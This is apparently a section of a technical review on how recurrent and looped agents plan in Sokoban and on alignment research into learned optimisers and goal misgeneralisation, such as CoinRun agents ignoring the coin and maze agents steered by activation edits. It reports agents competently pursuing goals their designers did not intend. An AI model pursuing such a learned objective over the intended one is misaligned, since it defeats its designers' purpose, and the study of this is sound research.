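The nine-layer network also shows that probes can decode a plan from a layer where editing it has little effect on behavior. Probes decoded the box routes clearly from layers 6 to 8 and were slightly more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, but edits redirected boxes much more often at layer 6. The later layers may mostly be using a route already selected at layer 6.

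### Three properties called recurrence

People use the word "recurrence" for three properties with different effects. A network may reuse its weights, applying the same learned operation to its own earlier results. It may make repeated passes over one input before it acts. It may also carry its state from one move to the next.

A network can reuse weights in this sense only if it loops or carries state, because it has no other way to build on its own results. Reusing weights adds no computation by itself, but it reduces what training has to discover. A network that loops can learn only once how to extend a route by one square, while a stack of separate layers has to learn it again in every layer. Looping also gives the agent more computation before it commits to a move, and carried state lets it spread its computation over several moves.

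The agents in these comparisons combine the properties in different ways. The table counts layers in sequence, leaving out the encoder and the output layers:

| Agent | Layers per move | Repeats layers within a move | Carries state between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) and DRC(1,9) | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| DRC(9,1) | 9 | No | Yes |
| ResNet of Bush and colleagues | 48 | No | No |
| Looped Actor | Up to 32 | Yes | No |
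| Untied transformer of Rusch and colleagues | 32 | No | No |
| DRC(3,3) as Rusch and colleagues used it | 9 | Yes | No |
| Recurrent agents of Anokhin and colleagues | 1 to 16 | No | Yes |
| Memoryless agents of Anokhin and colleagues | 1 to 16 | No | No |

The DRC differs from a ResNet in all three properties and in the number of layers. The two newest studies come closer to changing one of these at a time.

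### A transformer that loops but doesn't remember

Looped Actor repeats a block of two transformer layers, with a convolution at the start of each loop that mixes neighbouring squares. It adds the original board back in on every loop, as Bansal and colleagues' maze solvers do. After each loop it computes a probability for every action, and it stops when

D_KL(p_{ℓ−1} ‖ p_ℓ) < 0.001,

where p_ℓ is the set of action probabilities after loop ℓ and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. A rise from 70% to 72% for one action, with the others shrinking in proportion, gives about 0.00098. That is roughly the largest change that counts as settled.

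Rusch and colleagues trained it on unfiltered Boxoban levels for 100 million steps and compared it with three other agents:

- a single block that runs once, with the same 0.5 million weights
- 16 separate blocks in a row, with 8 million weights
- a DRC(3,3) with about 1 million weights, which starts from an empty state at every move

The single block learned essentially nothing. Looped Actor solved roughly twice as many levels as the 16 separate blocks, with a sixteenth of their weights, and did substantially better than the DRC. The results were similar in Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of a car's way, except that the single block learned a little. On 20 robot-arm tasks learned from recorded data, Looped Actor and the separate blocks had almost the same success rate (69.7% and 68.5%), far above the single block's 33.0%.

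The 16 separate blocks are as deep as Looped Actor at its maximum number of loops, so the difference in their results suggests that reusing weights helps. But the separate blocks are a weak baseline. If Looped Actor solved twice as many levels, the separate blocks solved at most about half of all the levels. Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, which also has separate layers and no memory, solved 87.8% after the same number of steps. The training methods differ, but a network doesn't need to loop to learn these levels.

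The learning rate may matter too, since Rusch and colleagues used the same settings for all their transformers. In Sesodia and colleagues' experiments on rings of nodes, a 32-layer transformer failed at the looped model's learning rate and usually succeeded at a lower one. The Boxoban result is good evidence that looping makes a transformer easier to train on Sokoban, but weaker evidence that separate layers can't do the same job.

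The comparison with the DRC is even harder to interpret. Rusch and colleagues removed the DRC's memory to study planning from the current board alone, so it couldn't continue an unfinished plan. The DRC also had nine layer applications per move, while Looped Actor could use 32. Taufeeque and colleagues' DRC, which kept its memory, solved 95.4% of unfiltered levels after 100 million steps.

More computation helped the looped design. Versions fixed at 4 or 8 loops did substantially worse than the adaptive version, and one fixed at 16 did equally well but took much longer to run. The adaptive version stopped before the sixteenth loop more than 95% of the time, and it averaged between 6 and about 10 loops in the levels it solved. A fixed 8 may have been too few because a minority of boards require many more loops than the average, and a mistake on one of those is enough to lose the level.

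### What Looped Actor knows about later pushes

To look for a plan, Rusch and colleagues used a solver to find the best solutions to 50,000 new levels. They trained probes to predict particular pushes in those solutions from Looped Actor's activations. Each prediction is one of 16 combinations of box and direction, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time.

| Push to predict | After 1 loop | After 16 loops |
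|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 75% |
| 4th | 30% | 45% |
| 16th | 27% | 30% |

Before any looping, a probe on the board alone predicted the first push 27% of the time and the sixteenth 16%. Choosing at random among pushes that aren't immediately blocked would get the first one right 42% of the time. So after one loop, Looped Actor's activations are only a little more informative than a simple check for walls. Fifteen more loops add much information about the next push but very little about the sixteenth.

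This horizon is much shorter than the DRC's, where probes could predict box moves about 50 steps ahead. But the two tests used different labels. Probes on the DRC predicted the agent's own later moves, while these probes predicted a solver's solution, and an agent may have a complete plan that differs from the solver's. The agents also have different incentives to plan far ahead. The DRC can keep a distant part of its plan until it needs it, whereas Looped Actor discards everything after each move, so working out the sixteenth push is useful to it only if that push affects the choice of the first.

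The probes were also more powerful than the one-square linear probes used on the DRC, because they could attend to the whole board. The comparison with the unprocessed board doesn't fully correct for this, since partly processed information may be easier for a probe to combine. More importantly, Rusch and colleagues didn't edit the activations to test whether the agent would follow a different plan. They showed that Looped Actor represents something about future pushes, but not that it uses this to choose the current one, so the evidence doesn't yet establish even look-ahead.

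The number of loops gives some indirect evidence of planning. In levels the agent solved, the average rose almost steadily from 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining, which resembles the DRC's need for more thinking steps when solutions are longer. In levels it failed, the number of loops had no clear relation to the pushes remaining. However, the loops stop when the action probabilities settle, and the probabilities might take longer to settle on a crowded board for reasons unrelated to planning.

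### Carrying computation from one move to the next

Anokhin and colleagues changed only whether the agent carries its state between moves. Their agents have ConvLSTM layers like the DRC's but run them once per move. Each layer can contain several "experts", which work in parallel and pool their results. The amount of computation per move is approximately

W ≈ L · E · C(d),

where L is the number of layers, E is the number of experts in each layer and C(d) is the cost of an expert of width d. A fixed budget can therefore pay for many narrow layers in sequence or a few layers with more work in each. The researchers tried different combinations at three budgets, with and without carried state, and trained each for 50 million steps. These are the best results on 1,000 unfiltered test levels:

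| Budget | With carried state | Without carried state |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 92.7% (4 layers) | 74.6% (8 layers) |
| Medium | 96.7% (4 layers) | 86.7% (8 layers) |
| Large | 98.7% (4 layers) | 93.0% (16 layers) |

Carried state improved the best result at every budget and reduced the number of layers needed to reach it. Average return per episode followed the same pattern. At the small budget, it was 9.2 for the best recurrent agent and 5.9 for the best memoryless one. The gap was largest with a single layer, where recurrent agents solved 86.0% of levels and memoryless agents solved 3.2%.

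A ConvLSTM has gates that manage memory, so removing the memory might handicap the network by leaving it with useless parts. To check this, Anokhin and colleagues repeated the experiment with simpler convolutional layers. The recurrent version of this network has just one additional connection, which feeds the last layer's output into the first layer at the next move. The recurrent agents again stopped benefiting from depth sooner than the non-recurrent ones.

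Anokhin and colleagues' conclusion that recurrence reduces the need for depth seems right, but part of the effect probably comes from difficulty in training, a possibility they also mention. With 16 layers at the large budget, the recurrent agent solved 88.6% of levels and the memoryless one 93.0%. A recurrent agent could in principle ignore its old state and play like the memoryless one, so its lower score must come from training rather than a limit on what the network can represent. Training traces errors back through 20 moves of 16 layers each, which makes a chain of 320 layers. A shallow recurrent network can still do very well, but the best depth might be greater with a better training method.

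The shallow agents seem to manage by filling in their plans as they move. The two-layer agent starts with a less complete plan than the four-layer agent but catches up within a few moves. The one-layer agent narrows the gap in plan completeness with the eight-layer agent but never closes it, although it solves about as many levels.

These measurements come from 906 levels that all the compared agents solved. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes levels where an agent ruined the puzzle before its plan was ready, which are the levels where a slow start would matter most. The researchers also decoded the plans without editing them, so the causal evidence for this kind of gradual planning still comes from the DRC.

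In a similar experiment, Anokhin and colleagues trained transformers on web text. A two-layer transformer that carried a state from each token to the next predicted text about as well as a 16-layer transformer without one. This suggests that carried state can substitute for depth outside convolutional networks and Sokoban. It isn't direct evidence about planning, because a model can get better at predicting text without representing future words.

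### How much computation a task can require

In all these experiments, more computation per decision helped, whether it came from layers, loops or earlier moves. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* that some tasks require the extra computation.

A policy can be modeled as a computer program that reads an n-symbol description of the current state and has a limited number of steps in which to choose between two actions. If a time limit g(n) grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n), then there is a task that some policy solves perfectly in time proportional to t(n), but on which every policy limited to g(n) steps does arbitrarily badly. For example, some tasks can be solved by a policy that takes about n³ steps, but not by any policy limited to n² steps.

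The proof constructs such a task, in which each state contains the text of a program and the correct action is the opposite of the one that program would choose there within the time limit. A policy with enough time can run the program and reverse its answer. A policy that runs within the limit will sometimes reach a state that contains its own text, where any action it chooses is wrong by definition. Because program length is bounded, the probability of reaching such a state has a lower bound above zero, so a large enough penalty can make the policy's average result arbitrarily bad.

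A second theorem concerns generalisation. Ghugare and colleagues constructed a task in which the agent must make a series of correct choices and all the training problems are short. A fast policy can match the best possible policy in training by memorising the answers, yet fail on infinitely many longer problems. A perfect training score is therefore not enough to determine whether an agent has learned a method that works on longer problems.

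The theorems prove that such tasks exist, but not that Sokoban is one of them or that reinforcement learning would find the slower, better policy. They also concern the total amount of computation, so they give no reason to prefer looping over a deeper stack of separate layers.

Rusch and colleagues adapted the construction to show the benefit of stopping early. Suppose one state in 10,000 needs 10,000 steps of computation and the rest need 10. A policy that adapts to the state uses about 11 steps on average, while one that always uses the same number needs 10,000 on every state to be right on all of them.

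### Testing the effect of repeated passes

To test whether more computation helps in practice, Ghugare and colleagues built a simple network that repeats one small block on the same input. On each pass, it updates its state c by

c_new = f · c + (1 − f) · u,

where u is a proposed new value and f is a gate between 0 and 1, both computed from the input and the current state. The state starts at zero on every move, so this network has repeated passes and reused weights but no memory.

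They compared ten passes through this block with a deep ResNet, which had roughly five times as many weights and used about twice as much computation, and with a small feed-forward network. In Boxpick, an agent picks up boxes on a grid and carries them to targets. In Lights Out, pressing a switch flips it and its neighbours, and the agent has to produce a given pattern. The results on some of the training tasks were:

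| Task | Ten passes | ResNet | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, moving four boxes to a neighbouring quarter of the board | 99.6% | 98.8% | 34.1% |
| Boxpick, four boxes with two out of place | 98.9% | 82.5% | 64.3% |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3% | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The looping network also did better than the ResNet on most of the test problems that required longer solutions than any training problem did. On Boxpick, the researchers tuned the ResNet's learning rate separately, which makes this comparison fairer than the one between Looped Actor and the network with 16 separate blocks.

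The large difference on Lights Out is less relevant to planning. The order of presses doesn't matter in that puzzle, and pressing a switch twice undoes the first press, so a solution is just a set of switches, which a network could learn to compute without considering any sequence of moves. Ghugare and colleagues didn't look for plans in any of their networks.

An agent with more computation might do better because it explores better and so collects more useful experience. Researchers tested this by training a passive agent on experience collected by another agent. A passive agent with five passes learned to play Boxpick much better than the one-pass agent that had collected the experience. In the reverse arrangement, a one-pass agent that learned from a five-pass agent's experience did worse than a one-pass agent learning from its own. The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from what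 the network can compute, because the one-pass agent's poor play already contained most of the information needed to learn good play.

Using one pass instead of five for a few moves hurt an agent's performance most in the first half of an episode. The effect fell towards zero by the end, when most boxes were in place. The DRC also paces early, in the first few moves of a level.

When Ghugare and colleagues looped an ordinary ResNet block instead of their own, additional passes helped much less. An LSTM block worked slightly better than theirs. Their block and the LSTM block both have gates, as the DRC's layers do, which may make it easier to keep the finished parts of a solution while working on the rest.

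### How far a plan can reach in a given number of layers

The architectures also differ in how quickly information can cross the board. The DRC's 3×3 convolutions move information one square per layer, so the nine layer applications per move in DRC(3,3) can carry it nine squares, not counting the encoder and pooling. Pooling reaches every square immediately but doesn't preserve where a value came from.

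Anokhin and colleagues' memoryless agents may improve with depth because each added layer lets information travel farther across the board. At the large budget, they solved 4.6% of levels with one layer, 52.9% with two, 78.5% with four, 92.0% with eight and 93.0% with sixteen. Success levels off at about the depth where information can cross the 8×8 playing area. A recurrent agent with one layer can move information just as far by waiting a few moves.

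Routes are often longer than the board is wide because they bend around walls. If a route grew by one square per layer from both the box and the target, nine layers could complete a route of about 18 squares. The DRC extends routes much more slowly. In Bush and colleagues' corridor levels, it needed two more thinking steps for a 14-square corridor than for a 4-square one. That is 18 more layer applications for 10 more squares, or roughly half a square per layer.

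Attention could in principle be much faster. The path merging that Saparov and colleagues found in graph transformers can double the reach with every layer:

| Layers | Extending one square at a time | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 32 |
| 9 | 9 | 512 |

Both columns are upper limits, and the graph transformers often fell short of theirs too. Doubling is also less suited to Sokoban than to a list of edges. To join two halves of a route, a network must already have computed that the second half will be passable when the box gets there. Walls are easy to account for, but it is hard to predict where other boxes will be by then, or whether the agent will be able to get behind the box to push it.

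Looped Actor probably stops looping once its confidence in the next action is high enough, without computing the rest of its plan. It used only about four more loops with 19 pushes remaining than with one. A network that doubled its plan with each loop would need between four and five more, while one that added a single push per loop would need 18. Looped Actor also has the attention that doubling would require. But if it doubled its plan, probes should have predicted the sixteenth push much more accurately after a few loops, and 15 more loops improved their accuracy by only three percentage points.

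Corridors of different lengths would provide a clearer test, as they did for the DRC. If the right first push depends on what lies at the far end, a network that doubles its reach with each loop should need about one more loop when the corridor grows from 8 squares to 16. A network that extends its route by one square per loop should need eight more.

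## Judging whether a planning network pursues a learned objective

In unfamiliar situations, a network that acts on reflex will often fail by doing something useless, while a network that plans may find new ways to reach its goal, even if nobody wanted that goal. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, therefore care which networks plan and what goals they plan toward.

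*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, that network is called a learned optimiser, or mesa-optimiser.

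Such a network has an objective of its own, O_mesa, which may differ from the training objective, O_base. Hubinger and colleagues summarise the relationship as

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)].

Training chooses the weights θ by how well the policy π_θ scores on O_base, and never directly compares O_base with the learned objective. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks red things will score as well as one that seeks doors. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the first agent will navigate skilfully to the red objects instead of the doors.

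### Conditions that should favour learned optimisers

Hubinger and colleagues used theoretical arguments to predict when training would produce planning networks that pursue a learned objective. Later experiments provide evidence about most of these predictions, although few were designed to test them.

One prediction concerns diverse tasks. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has a total optimisation power P. It spends f(x) of this on building a network that can do an amount x of its own optimisation in each situation, and divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

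(P − f(x))/N + x.

With the invented values P = 100 and f(x) = x², the best choices are:

| Situations (N) | Best x | Prepared in training, per situation | Total | Total if x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

A network trained on two situations relies almost entirely on ready-made responses, but with twenty, training works best when it develops only the network's own ability to optimise.

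The relevant evidence comes from experiments that change the training data but not the network. Saparov and colleagues found that transformers trained on random graphs searched much less reliably than those trained on graphs designed to prevent shortcuts, which suggests that a large number of different problems isn't enough to teach reliable search. A direct test for the DRC would train copies on different numbers of levels and compare how far ahead probes could read their plans.

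Hubinger and colleagues also expected pressure towards compact solutions to help networks learn to plan, because a short procedure for finding routes takes less room than a long list of routes. Comparing networks that reuse weights with networks that don't can test this. Looped Actor's advantage over a transformer with separate weights for each layer is consistent with the prediction, but it concerns performance rather than planning. ResNets also have separate weights for each layer and still form plans that guide their behaviour, so compactness doesn't seem necessary for planning, though it may make planning easier to learn.

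The same ResNets are also relevant to two other conditions, computation at run time and state kept between steps. Hubinger and colleagues singled out recurrent networks because saving intermediate results gives a network more time to finish a computation. The performance results from the thinking-time experiments and from the comparisons of agents with and without carried state support this reasoning, but the ResNets form plans without any memory.

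"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicted that penalising computing time would discourage learned optimisers. The DRC's pacing is a partial test of this, since the agent kept delaying even though every step reduced its reward. But the recurrent ticks within a step carried no penalty, so most of its planning was never penalised.

Training improves a network gradually, so it may never find a good search algorithm if most of the algorithm has to be in place before any of it helps. Hubinger and colleagues call this reachability. This prediction is less famous than others, but it probably has the best support. Transformers trained on star graphs fail in this way, and adding easier problems to their training often helps.

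### What would count as an objective

A decoded plan shows what a network is about to do, but not what goal it serves. When Bush and colleagues made the DRC take a longer route, they counted an edit as successful only if the agent still solved the level. Successful edits therefore changed the agent's route but not its purpose.

To find an objective, researchers would need to identify a signal that ranks candidate plans, then show that changing it redirects the planning. The network should replace its old plan with one that suits the altered signal, without being given the new route. The same edit should also have a predictable effect on many boards.

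In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues argued that the DRC already settles whether learned optimisers that act as agents exist. They proposed the strength of the activations in the path channels as the objective, and compared it to a value function. This objective omits the step penalty in the training reward, a difference they considered harmless.

This signal ranks routes by how soon and how firmly they connect, not by how good the result would be. It also has arbitrary biases. In one level with two equally good routes, the tie breaks in favour of "down" because the weights by which "down" reinforces itself are larger than those for "right". It would be odd to call this bias part of the agent's objective. The DRC fits a loose reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, but it is still doubtful whether it explicitly represents its objective, as the definition requires, especially since the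 search for a value attached to each plan failed.

The target squares are a more natural candidate. Routes grow backward from them, and eight of the DRC's 96 channels mainly mark targets, though some also mark boxes or the agent. One could write a target mark into these channels at an empty square and see whether a route grows from it and a box follows. The edit might not last, because every layer receives the real board again on every tick. Taufeeque and colleagues earlier tried to change which target the agent would fill next by editing along a probe's direction, but this had almost no effect.

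Even if an edit made the network push a box onto bare floor, its objective might be unchanged, because the network might now represent the floor as a target. To change the objective, an edit would have to make the network treat some other kind of square as worth filling while still representing correctly which squares are targets. At present, the target marks are good evidence of where the DRC's plans end, but much weaker evidence of a separate objective that makes those squares desirable.

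The tree-climbing transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues also starts from the goal, but the goal is part of its input, so changing the goal just gives the network a different problem. The chess transformer Leela comes closer to pursuing a learned objective, since reducing its preference for safety changed its choice in thousands of puzzles without anyone specifying the new move. But this preference acts late in the computation and ranks only single moves, and it sometimes overrides the network's look-ahead instead of directing it.

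### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but uses them for something other than the intended goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level in training. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still travelled skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

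The DRC's mistakes in the corridor levels are different, because a few thinking steps usually prevent them. The agent was pursuing the right goal but hadn't finished planning how to reach it. Langosco and colleagues would call this a capability failure.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" formally defines goal misgeneralization by behaviour alone. The agent must get a low reward, and its actions must be more probable under a model of an agent pursuing some reward than under a model of policies that pursue none. An agent can meet this definition without planning. The paper's CoinRun agents were feed-forward networks, and a learned tendency to run right while avoiding obstacles would explain their behaviour.

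The experiment also gives a reason not to infer an agent's goal from its value head. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value a location. The DRC also has an actor and a critic, so even a complete account of its value predictions might not reveal what its policy pursues.

More varied training helps. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins placed anywhere in the level.

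However, designers may not know which variation to include. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and what the agent gets. If one level in 1,000 has a misplaced coin worth 10 points, ignoring it lowers the average reward by only 0.01, but the regret on that level is 10. The paper proves that an agent can misgeneralise while nearly maximising average reward, but not while nearly minimising its worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, although they didn't always find the policy the theory describes.

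### Attempts to locate and alter goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of Langosco and colleagues' other agents, a feed-forward network that had learned to reach cheese near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

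In the maze-solving network that Mini and colleagues studied, eleven of the 128 channels in a middle layer tracked the cheese. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze, and editing all eleven channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Many of the edits had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network, which makes it unclear whether they redirected the agent or only hid its original target. Editing a target in Sokoban would raise the same ambiguity.

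Their results don't suggest that the network compares destinations on a single scale. Subtracting a "cheese" vector from the activations made the agent seek cheese less, but adding it had no effect. Adding a "top-right" vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the agent away. The straight-line distance to the cheese also helped predict the agent's choice, even after the researchers controlled for path length. If the agent compared routes by their length, the straight-line distance through walls should not affect its choice.

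A study of a transformer had less success in changing behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, a written map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Probes could locate the goal approximately. Before the model had written any reasoning, a decoder predicted its first five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to decode, but long sequences were harder.

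Arghal and colleagues then patched in activations from maps with the goal or the agent in a different place. This changed the model's actions only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Neither result isolates a goal that the model uses to plan, because patching every layer at the grid tokens is close to rewriting the map, and patching just before the answer may only copy over a finished decision.

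The model also seemed to be attracted to keys. When the map contained a key that opened nothing, the model collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games.

### One goal or many

On a deflationary view, these networks run collections of learned heuristics, and "objective" is a description that observers add. The maze agent's choice between cheese and corner depended on the layout, and irrelevant details can change the DRC's plan. If a single objective governed a network's behavior, we would expect it to be easier to find.

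Goals can steer a planner that has no single objective. In Sokoban, a network can plan a separate route to each target, and competition between routes can settle most conflicts. If training had tied those routes to the wrong squares, the network would use the same mechanism to push boxes there just as competently.

Several attractions can also add up to consistent choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 convolutional agents to find a coloured shape in a maze, and most of them then to find a second one. In tests with two objects, they modelled the agent's choices by giving each object a score s:

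P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

When object A's score is 1 higher than another object's, the agent reaches A first 73% of the time. In about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, although the agents had never been trained to choose between unfamiliar objects. Agents trained on one goal and then a second often remained attracted to features of the first. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

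Brown and Young measured behaviour and did not look for plans, so their agents might be following cues. Still, the result weakens the inference that an agent with many local goals will behave erratically. It also means that an agent's latest reward may not reliably predict what it will pursue, because older goals can remain active.

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would give a network enough structure to have a coherent objective, but acknowledged that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient. The DRC suggests that search isn't sufficient, because the network selects among routes for each box but has no known way of ranking complete solutions to the level.
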